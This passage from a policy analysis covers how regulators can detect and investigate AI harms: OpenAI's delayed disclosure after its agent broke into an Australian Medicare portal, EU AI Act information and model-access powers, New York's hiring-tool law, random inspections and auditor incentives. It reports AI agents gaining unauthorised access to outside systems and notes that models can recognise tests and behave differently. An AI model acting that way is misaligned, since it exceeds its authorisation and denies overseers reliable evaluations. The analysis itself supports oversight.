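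Without an account or password, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

OpenAI discovered this only because its agents also broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, which led the company to begin reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The table combines Information Age's timeline with dates from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Some accounts date the Medicare breach to 18 June because of the time difference with the United States.

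| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
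| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |

Albanese made the breach public on 23 September. OpenAI apologised days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company had delayed because it wanted to give the government a full account, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). It accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

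A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Australian law already sets a 72-hour limit for reporting some cyber incidents at critical infrastructure (Wotton Kearney, *Cyber Reporting Obligations Guide*, 2025), but the duty falls on whoever is responsible for the infrastructure, not on an AI developer whose agent breaks in. If the same limit had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, the report would have been due by 15 August, almost four weeks before it arrived. The AI Act's general 15-day limit would have made it due by 27 August. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, called it the latest rogue AI incident that the company had not known about for months.

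A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a monitoring duty. Otherwise, a company that monitors its agents closely will have more to report than one that does not. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff for urgent review.

The government also lost time. OpenAI's email sat unread for about a day and a half, and more than a week passed before it reached the Prime Minister's office. A mandatory report should go to a staffed contact point at the regulator, with a duty to pass on urgent cases.

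### What the rapid review recommended

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* with several other agencies. The review found the timeliness and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate", but called the company's later engagement constructive. It also found that the government had well-tested processes for malicious cyber activity, but had not designed them to recognise a novel incident like this one. The review was not independent, because Services Australia, whose handling of the email was part of the events, helped conduct it.

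The review's third recommendation was that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended) and cyber incidents involving AI agents. The review did not specify a deadline. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but they set no reporting rule or start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted. Rapid notification is also one of the six duties planned for frontier companies, so the deadline may appear in the bill that sets up their regulator.

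The fourth recommendation was to explore ways to support timely reporting, including of near misses. The review suggested legal protection for people who make these reports, similar to Australia's existing "limited use" rules for cyber incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Those rules restrict how the government can use information a company shares about an attack, so that the company will ask for help without fearing it is handing evidence to a regulator.

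Unless companies are required to report near misses, they decide for themselves which ones to disclose. OpenAI decided that its agent's activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its criterion for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". But the tabled documents describe a failed attempt to reach non-public data, which a safety regulator would want to know about.

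It is hard to decide how much protection to give those who report their own mistakes. In the United States, pilots can report theirs to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator then generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation, but not for a crime or an accident. An AI law could similarly protect prompt reports of near misses while still letting the regulator punish serious harm, or a company that hid what it knew. If the law protected everything in a report, a developer could avoid enforcement for a breach by reporting it.

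### Complaints

Complaints bring regulators cases that companies would rather not report. Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they have not been harmed. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not give the complainant a right to a decision. Under Article 89, companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model can also complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, giving reasons and describing the facts. These companies may be better informed than the public because they test the model in their own products, but they also depend on the developer they would be accusing.

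To complain, someone has to notice a problem and connect it to AI, which the small business could do only by guessing. New York City's law on hiring algorithms shows what can happen when enforcement depends on complaints from people who face the same difficulty.

#### New York City's Local Law 144

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) regulates automated employment decision tools, which employers use to screen applicants and candidates for promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for race and gender bias each year, and they must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Penalties run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500, according to Langley (2026), in *NYC Local Law 144*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023 and relied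 mostly on complaints to find violations in the first two years.

Applicants are supposed to learn about the tool from the employer's notice. If the employer breaks the law by not giving notice, applicants do not know that there is anything to complain about.

*Null Compliance* (2024) measured compliance in the law's early months. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, 155 students on an undergraduate course at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, much as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports (under 5% of the employers) and 13 notices (just over 3%).

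These numbers do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools. Others may have decided that the law did not apply to them, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore say it is exempt because a recruiter considers the score along with everything else. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no audit on its website is breaking the law or is exempt. A regulator relying on the same public information could not tell either.

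In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time. Some complaints may never have arrived, because three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline did not reach the right department.

The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They did not prove that the 17 were breaches, but the gap suggests that the department's checks were poor as well as rare. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective",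 according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

So far, reform has mostly consisted of promises to improve administration. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department committed to most of them. Better call handling and more checks on the department's own initiative should help. But Langley's June 2026 summary lists the same basic duties, and an employer can still decide that its own tool is out of scope. The remedy would be to require every employer that uses a screening tool to say so, even if it claims an exemption, as the EU does with developers.

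New York's experience is the best available test of enforcing an AI duty through complaints, though it covers only one city and one kind of tool. Low penalties may also have contributed to the low compliance, and the quality of the audits that employers did publish is a separate problem. Still, the city has millions of workers and received only two complaints in two years, which is a strong reason not to treat a lack of complaints as a sign that companies are obeying the law.

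### Whistleblowers

An employee may know things that applicants and officials cannot see. For example, an engineer at the software company might remember a meeting where managers dropped the test on small firms to meet a launch date. If the engineer reported this, the regulator would learn that the test is missing and that the company knew.

The AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches. The directive protects current and former staff, contractors and job applicants from retaliation. If an employer penalizes someone who has reported a breach, it has to prove that it had another reason. The AI Office has run a tool for anonymous reports since November 2025.

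California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. In Australia, company law protects people who report misconduct to the financial regulators or to another federal authority prescribed by the government. Australia would need to prescribe a new AI regulator in the same way, or create a separate protection for people who report to it.

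Whistleblowers are rare, and legal protection does not remove the personal risks. The relevant team may have only five people, so the employer may soon work out who made an anonymous report. Specialists who want to stay in a small industry may keep quiet even if their current employer cannot punish them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission tries to compensate for these risks by paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. AI penalties could fund similar rewards, although rewards also attract weak tips that the regulator's staff would have to read.

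Whistleblowers also cannot report what nobody inside knows. If the software company never thought about small firms, its engineers have no secret to reveal.

### Random inspections

Inspections can find breaches that no one has reported. If the regulator chooses some of its targets at random, it can also learn how common breaches are and whether its inspections do any good.

The best-known evidence comes from workplace safety. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, studied a California programme that randomly selected workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection. Inspectors usually go where accidents have just happened, and injury rates tend to fall after an unusually bad year even if nobody visits. This spoils most studies of inspections, but random selection solved the problem.

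The researchers compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible for inspection but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 18%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%, also with a wide interval. They found no evidence that inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or company survival.

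The study weakens the claim that inspections necessarily eliminate jobs or drive firms out of business. But an AI regulator should not expect the same 9.4%. A safety inspector can see an unguarded machine, whereas an AI inspector has to request and understand test records. Fixing the machine is also often cheap, while fixing an AI system may mean retraining a model. California's researchers could count injuries from insurance claims, but nobody keeps a comparable record of creditworthy businesses that banks refused to lend to.

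Random selection itself carries over better. If a regulator inspects 100 randomly chosen deployers and finds that 20 have not monitored their systems, it can estimate that between 13% and 29% of all deployers are in breach. It cannot estimate this from complaints, because people who complain are not a representative sample. The regulator needs a reasonably complete list of deployers to draw from, which is another argument for a register that includes private ones. Random selection makes little sense for frontier developers, because there are few enough for a regulator to inspect them all.

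Purely random inspection wastes visits on companies that pose little danger. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimated that the US workplace safety agency could have prevented up to about twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect. They could estimate this only because a federal programme had assigned some of the agency's inspections at random.

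### Ranking cases by risk

A regulator with more leads than staff has to decide which to pursue. Farthing and colleagues proposed that severity, extent and relative likelihood of harm should help define high-risk AI. A regulator can rank cases in much the same way, using the likelihood of a breach:

priority = severity × people or businesses affected per year × probability of a breach

In the example below, severity is 1 for an inconvenience, 10 for a serious loss of money or opportunity, and 100 for serious injury or death. All the figures are invented.

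| Possible case | Severity | Affected per year | Probability of a breach | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital triage tool, after two incident reports | 100 | 5,000 | 0.3 | 150,000 |
| Software company that sells the credit-scoring tool to 12 banks | 10 | 24,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| Recruitment tool missing from the register, no complaints | 10 | 50,000 | 0.2 | 100,000 |
| The bank that refused the small business, one complaint | 10 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 10,000 |
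| Shop chatbot that does not disclose that it is AI, 300 complaints | 1 | 8,000 | 0.9 | 7,200 |

The ranking puts the recruitment tool ahead of the chatbot, whereas a regulator that followed the volume of complaints would start with the chatbot and never reach the recruitment tool. The ranking also changes how the regulator should handle the small business's complaint. The bank alone is a fairly low priority, but the same missing test affects customers of 12 banks, so the regulator should open the case at the software company and use the complaint as evidence. If the test is missing, the regulator can then ask each bank what monitoring it did.

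The numbers look more precise than they are. Raising the recruitment tool's probability from 0.2 to 0.3 would make its score equal to the hospital's. The severity weights are value judgements, and counting people can lead a regulator to overlook a small group that suffers badly, such as patients with a rare condition. A sensible regulator would examine every credible report of a death or grave injury, whatever its score.

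Companies may also work out that a low score makes an inspection unlikely, which makes fines a weaker deterrent. Choosing perhaps a fifth of inspections at random would keep some pressure on them and make the probabilities in the table more accurate. For instance, if random checks showed that 40% of recruitment tools lacked proper testing, the recruitment case would rise to 200,000 and move to the top of the list, even with no complaints.

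## Obtaining documents and testing the AI system

A regulator that suspects the software company never tested its tool on small firms needs evidence that will hold up in court. Investigators usually start with the least intrusive step. They ask for documents, question staff, visit the premises if the answers look incomplete, and test the product. A law has to grant each of these powers, because a company can generally turn away an official who has no legal right to insist.

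In the EU, an official's powers to obtain documents and test AI depend on what the official is investigating and who supervises it. The AI Office has, in some ways, broader powers over the AI systems that the omnibus assigned to it than over AI models.

| Step | AI system under a national authority | AI system under the AI Office | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Documentation and datasets | The same | Documentation and other information needed to check compliance |
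| Interviews | Depends on national law | Questions to staff during an inspection | No direct power |
| Inspection | Yes, without notice | Yes, at premises in the EU | No direct power |
| Technical test | Yes, with source code as a last resort | The same | Yes, with access up to that of the developer's employees |

The delay to the high-risk duties holds up most national investigations, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that it does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

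### Requests for documents

A regulator needs to be able to demand documents from the company it suspects and from anyone else who holds them. Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, can already require third parties to produce documents, so in a case against the bank it could probably obtain the software company's test records, even though it could not penalise the software company for the missing test.

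Under the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must give the market surveillance authority full access to its documentation and to its training, validation and testing data. The European Commission's *Article 74* page limits this to what is relevant and necessary for the authority's work. The authority can learn things from the data that the documents leave out. For example, a test report may give one error rate for all business customers, when hardly any of the customers in the test data were small businesses.

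Article 74 places this duty on developers. To get a bank's records, an authority relies on the EU's general market surveillance law and on the deployer's duty to cooperate. A third company may also hold some of the evidence, for instance if it supplies the general-purpose model that the scoring tool runs on. An authority that cannot get the information it needs about that model can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever the Office considers relevant, according to the European Commission's *Article 75*.

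*Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, on ai-act-law.eu, lets the AI Office seek information about the AI systems it supervises through a simple request or a formal decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but any reply must be correct. A formal decision obliges the company to answer in full, though it can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice. The AI Office can also order a company to retain data and documents, and should do so early because the Act allows companies to delete some system logs after six months.

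According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request for information from the developer of a general-purpose model must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. The developer's lawyers may write the answer, but the developer remains responsible for it. A file that does not open is treated as not received.

In EU competition cases, a company must hand over existing documents and answer factual questions, but the Commission cannot force it to admit a breach. The company may also withhold confidential advice given by independent lawyers, but not advice given by its in-house lawyers. The same principles would probably apply to the Commission's AI cases. A company cannot withhold a document simply because it contains trade secrets, though secrecy rules limit what officials may do with it.

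A company that gives a national authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*. The maximum for breaching the main duties is €15 million or 3%, so a company with a serious breach to hide might decide that a misleading answer is worth the risk. Developers of general-purpose AI models have less reason to mislead a regulator. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the maximum fine for ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly is the same as for the breach itself, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

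### Interviews and inspections

Documents may show that a test is missing without showing why, so investigators also need to question staff. ASIC can require a person to answer questions on oath, and refusing without a reasonable excuse is a crime. The person must answer even if the answer might incriminate them, but if they object before answering, prosecutors generally cannot use the answer against them.

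Orrick (2024), a law firm, noted that the AI Act does not directly empower the Commission to interview developers of general-purpose models, take statements from them or inspect them, except when it acts as a market surveillance authority. The EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms do give the Commission such powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can instead open a "structured dialogue" with a developer about its internal testing and safeguards, but this depends largely on the developer's goodwill.

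The omnibus filled this gap for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The Office's officials may enter a company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, and seal rooms or files during the inspection. They may also ask staff to explain what they find, and record the answers. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's permission first. The judge may check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether it is necessary.

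These powers stop at the EU's borders, and the largest developers keep most of their engineers and records in the United States. The AI Office can inspect remotely, but then it sees only what the company connects it to. Because the rules for systems and models differ, officials could enter a developer's Dublin office to investigate its chatbot but not the model behind it. The law allows them to use what they find for any purpose under the AI Act, so papers from the chatbot inspection might support a case about the model, though the developer would probably contest that.

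### Testing an AI system

Market surveillance authorities have long bought products such as toys and toasters under a false name and taken them apart. EU law lets them do the same with AI systems, and Article 74 of the AI Act allows them to do it remotely. An official could open an ordinary customer account and submit invented applications, and the company would not know which ones were tests. This works for products that anyone can buy, but a tool sold only to banks under contract is harder to buy secretly, so the authority would need the developer to provide access. Developers usually do this through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send inputs to another and receive the results.

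Source code is the last resort. An authority must give reasons for requesting it and meet two conditions:

1. it needs the code to assess whether the high-risk system meets the Act's requirements;
2. it has exhausted tests and checks based on the developer's data and documents, or they have proved insufficient.

In a case like the credit-scoring tool, the conditions protect developers while limiting the authority only slightly. An investigator can learn the tool's error rates by running it, without reading its code. The code would be useful if the results did not match the company's description, for example if the company claimed that the tool ignored a borrower's postcode but changing the postcode changed the score.

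### Access to a general-purpose model

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, but only if information requests have not produced enough to judge. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It does not have to request information first when investigating these risks. In both cases, it must consult the board of member states before evaluating the model.

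The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out what access a developer must give. A decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set a minimum speed, so that a developer cannot comply by providing a connection too slow for thousands of test questions. Article 2 lists several kinds of access, which reveal different things.

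| Access | What it could help testers find out |
|---|---|
| API | How the model answers the questions they send |
| Internal access | How versions or tools that the public cannot use behave |
| Source code | How the developer's programs run the model and its safeguards |
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | What happens inside the model, and what it can do after further training |
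| Hosting infrastructure | Which safeguards and monitoring actually operate |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state during use | What causes a particular behaviour |

The list is not exhaustive, and the Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. After the Medicare incident, for example, a test through the public interface would have been run on a safer version than the internal agent that broke in. But the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not demand the weights to check a fault that anyone can reproduce through the API.

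The Commission can also require the developer to disable logging that tracks its access, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation reliable and confidential. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions, work out what officials suspected and adjust the model to pass. Refusing access carries the same maximum fine as ignoring an information request.

### Choosing independent experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. Under Article 4 it usually has to advertise for them, and it can keep a list of approved experts to draw on later. It can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly.

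Article 3 governs the experts' independence. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with that or any other developer in at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider any earlier evaluations the expert has done for the Commission. Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout their appointment.

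The regulation requires the Commission to take these links into account, but none of them automatically disqualifies an expert. This is probably unavoidable with so few qualified people to choose from, and it means that how well the safeguard works depends on how strictly the Commission applies it. A developer may object to an expert in writing, giving reasons, but it has no veto, unlike developers that voluntarily give access to outside evaluators.

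### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to worry about this much access. An expert who studies one company's training methods might later work for a competitor. Weights are an even bigger concern, because anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its safeguards. If the Commission held a copy, thieves would have another target. Disabling the logs adds to the danger, because the developer might no longer notice an intruder using the Commission's account.

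The law addresses most of these concerns by placing limits on officials and experts. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, protect it against cyberattacks, and delete it once they no longer need it. Outside experts must follow the same rules. The Commission must assess an expert's security before appointing them, and can dismiss one who fails to protect secrets.

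Confidentiality is harder to protect once the Commission opens a case, because the developer has to see the evidence against it, and some of that evidence may come from competitors or customers. The Commission can require whoever supplied a document to mark the secrets in it and justify each claim. If the supplier does not, the Commission may treat the document as containing no secrets. The developer receives redacted copies of the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings. The full versions generally go only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not show them to the developer. If the Commission decides to disclose something despite a claim of secrecy, it must first give the supplier a week to object.

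These rules are fairly strong as written, but they cannot undo a leak of the model's weights. The regulation permits two precautions but does not require them. Testers could reduce the risk of a leak by working on the developer's own computers, so that no copy of the weights leaves the building. The Commission could also keep its own secure log of what its testers do, to replace the one it asks the developer to turn off.

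### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents such developers in the EU. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which is a little confusing because the Act distinguishes simple requests from binding decisions for AI systems but not for models.

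Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's information requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. They had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions. The Commission also asked a smaller group of developers of the most advanced models about safety and security, including how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine, Euractiv reported.

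The Commission did not publish the recipients' names. *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, which appeared soon afterwards, reported that the Commission would not confirm whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them.

By October, OpenAI was under public scrutiny over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic was under scrutiny because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report.

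In November, the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

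The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, though legal experts had questioned that reading in October. The dispute also affects what evidence the Commission can obtain, because it may request only information it needs to check compliance with the Act. If the Act does not cover internal research, a developer could argue that it does not have to answer questions about that research.

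### The problem of self-declaration

In its first four months of enforcement, the Commission has, as far as the public knows, only asked companies for information about themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and several politicians and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, objected that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found.

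For example, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and applies its strictest duties, if training the model took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer counts the calculations and notifies the Commission. A fine for misleading answers deters false counts only if someone might discover them, perhaps from chip purchases, cloud bills or a whistleblower. Evaluation results are easier to check because officials with access to the same version of the model can repeat the test.

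The letter's signatories want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Requests were still a reasonable place to start, since the law normally requires the Commission to try them before testing a model for compliance. But if it accepts the replies without checking any of them, companies will learn that a well-written answer is enough. The Commission could prevent that with little effort by repeating a few of the reported evaluations, chosen at random.

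### What a technical test can establish

A test can show that an AI system fails on particular inputs, how often it fails, and whether the developer's published figures are accurate. One successful demonstration is also enough to prove that a model has a dangerous ability.

Proving that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder than proving that it has one. Testers may miss the ability because they chose the wrong instructions or gave the model too little time. If they run *n* independent trials and see no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean trials, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in every million uses. This estimate also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Researchers have found that some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, which would make the estimate too optimistic.

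Developers update their AI systems often, so a test in December may reveal little about the version used to refuse a loan in March. The regulator needs the version that was running in March. It also needs the deployer's settings, because the same tool may wrongly refuse many borrowers at a bank that requires a high score and few at a bank that accepts a lower one.

Testing an AI system cannot show whether the company tested it before release. Regulators usually prove the breach of a process duty, such as the duty to test, through documents and witnesses. A technical test helps show how much harm the breach caused.

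### Investigating the credit-scoring tool

If a guardrail law protects small companies and gives one regulator all of these powers, the regulator should write to the software company and the bank on the same day, so that neither can warn the other, and order both to keep their records.

| Request to the software company | Request to the bank |
|---|---|
| Test reports, with results by customer turnover, version and date | The instructions and accuracy figures it received with the tool |
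| Training and test data, with the number of small firms in each | The score it requires for credit, and how often staff overrule the tool |
| Messages and minutes about which tests to run | Its monitoring reports and complaints from applicants |
| Release dates of each version, and a list of customers | Applications, scores and decisions, with each applicant's turnover |
| Access to the version that scored the small business | Repayment records for past loans |

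If the software company admits that it has no test on small firms, the regulator has its main evidence of a breach before it has calculated anything. The bank's monitoring reports would show whether it too broke guardrail 4. A technical test can then measure how often the tool wrongly refuses a creditworthy business:

wrong-refusal rate = creditworthy firms that the tool refuses ÷ all creditworthy firms in the sample

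Nobody knows which refused firms were creditworthy, because they never got a loan to repay. The regulator can instead take firms that fully repaid loans made before the bank bought the tool, and run the tool on their original applications. Each refusal counts as an error. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Firms that repaid | Refused by the tool | Wrong-refusal rate | 95% confidence interval |
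|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 400 | 20 | 5% | 3% to 8% |
| Small firms, first sample | 20 | 3 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| Small firms, larger sample | 200 | 30 | 15% | 11% to 21% |

In the first sample, the tool appears three times as likely to make an error against a small firm as against a large one. But with only 20 small firms, the true rate could be as low as 5%, the same as for large firms, so the software company could dismiss the result as chance. Combining the 400 large firms with the first 20 small ones would also hide the problem, because the overall error rate would be only 5.5%.

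The larger sample finds the same 15% but is far more convincing. The gap between small and large firms is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.054

or 5.4 points. The true gap is therefore probably between about 5 and 15 points. Margins shrink slowly, and halving this one would take four times as many firms of both sizes. If one bank does not have enough small borrowers, the regulator can combine records from several of the software company's customers, provided that it applies the same required score to all of them.

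A larger sample of these firms would still be biased. They all passed the bank's earlier checks, so the sample leaves out sound businesses that a cautious loan officer would have refused, and the tool may do even worse on those. The regulator should also count how often the tool approves firms that later default, because otherwise a tool that approved everyone would get a perfect score.

The software company would struggle to argue that it had taken "reasonable steps" if the regulator had found the fault using 600 old loan files and the company's own tool.

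## Using outside auditors and resident examiners

Investigating the credit-scoring tool would take 600 loan files, the records of two companies and several people able to interpret them. No regulator can do that for every high-risk system on the market, so regulators have to rely on checks by others. The developer can assess its own system, or an outside auditor can do it. At a few very large companies, examiners can also work inside the firm all year. These arrangements save the regulator work, but it then needs a way to tell whether the checks are any good.

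### Who performs the conformity assessment

Self-assessment is quick and cheap, and the developer knows its system better than anyone. It also leaves a signed record that a regulator can later use against a company that lied. But it won't reveal problems the developer never thought about. If nobody at the software company considered small firms when testing the tool, nobody is likely to consider them when assessing it. An outside auditor may spot the gap, but it charges a fee and has a reason to keep the client happy. A regulator that does the assessment itself doesn't have that conflict of interest, but products may wait months for its approval.

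Farthing and colleagues argued that self-assessment alone should not be enough for a certificate. They suggested that outside auditors assess most high-risk systems and that the regulator assess the very high-risk ones, perhaps only for certain uses. The credit-scoring tool would presumably go to an auditor. This split puts the regulator's scarce officials where a mistake would do the most harm. But a regulator that has certified a system may be reluctant to admit later that it was unsafe, so separate teams should probably handle certification and enforcement.

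The EU relies much more on self-assessment. Article 43 of the AI Act sets out who assesses each kind of high-risk system.

| High-risk AI system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as recruitment and personal credit scoring | The developer |
| Biometric systems, if the developer has fully applied the EU's harmonised technical standards | The developer or an outside body, as the developer prefers |
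| Other biometric systems | An outside body |
| AI in products that other EU safety law covers, such as medical devices | Whoever that law requires, often an outside body |

The Act calls the outside bodies "notified bodies". For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority takes their place. A developer that substantially modifies its system needs a new assessment.

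EU legislators limited the role of outside bodies partly because few certifiers had experience with AI. The Commission can later extend that role to more of the listed uses. Until then, a company that sells a tool for scoring individual borrowers will certify its own tool.

### When the audited company pays the auditor

Even where the AI Act requires an outside auditor, called a notified body, the developer can usually choose any approved one and pays its fee. The auditor must not have a stake in the system or have helped design it. But it still has a reason to please the developer, because if it fails a client it may lose next year's fee. Even without a bribe, it can choose an easier test or accept a weak explanation.

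A good reputation is worth money to an auditor, which should discourage bad audits if the people who rely on its certificates can tell them from good ones. A borrower cannot tell the difference.

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state's regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

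1. they assigned auditors to factories at random;
2. they paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover proper measurements;
3. they sent other engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements, known as back-checks;
4. in the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but back-checks showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard.

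The factories then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the factories under the old system, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. The legal limits and penalties had not changed, but a factory far above the limit could no longer expect its auditor to hide the violation. The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its regular audits in 2015.

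### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI

An AI regulator could copy most of this. It could approve auditors for particular fields, such as lending or medicine, and pick one at random for each system. Developers would pay a levy into a fund, which the regulator would use to pay auditors a fixed fee. The auditor would send its report to the regulator and the developer at the same time. This would address a problem that Farthing and colleagues noted in New York, where some employers did not publish hiring-tool audits with poor results.

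Back-checks are harder to copy. Suppose an auditor gains *g* by wrongly passing a system and loses *L* if the regulator finds out. The auditor has a financial reason to be honest only if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *g*

where *p* is the chance of a back-check and *q* is the chance that the back-check exposes the error. For example, assume that a false pass is worth A$30,000 and that the regulator back-checks 10% of audits. If a back-check exposes 90% of errors, the auditor must stand to lose more than about A$333,000. If it exposes only 30%, the loss has to exceed A$1 million. The regulator could instead triple the number of back-checks, but then it would need far more staff.

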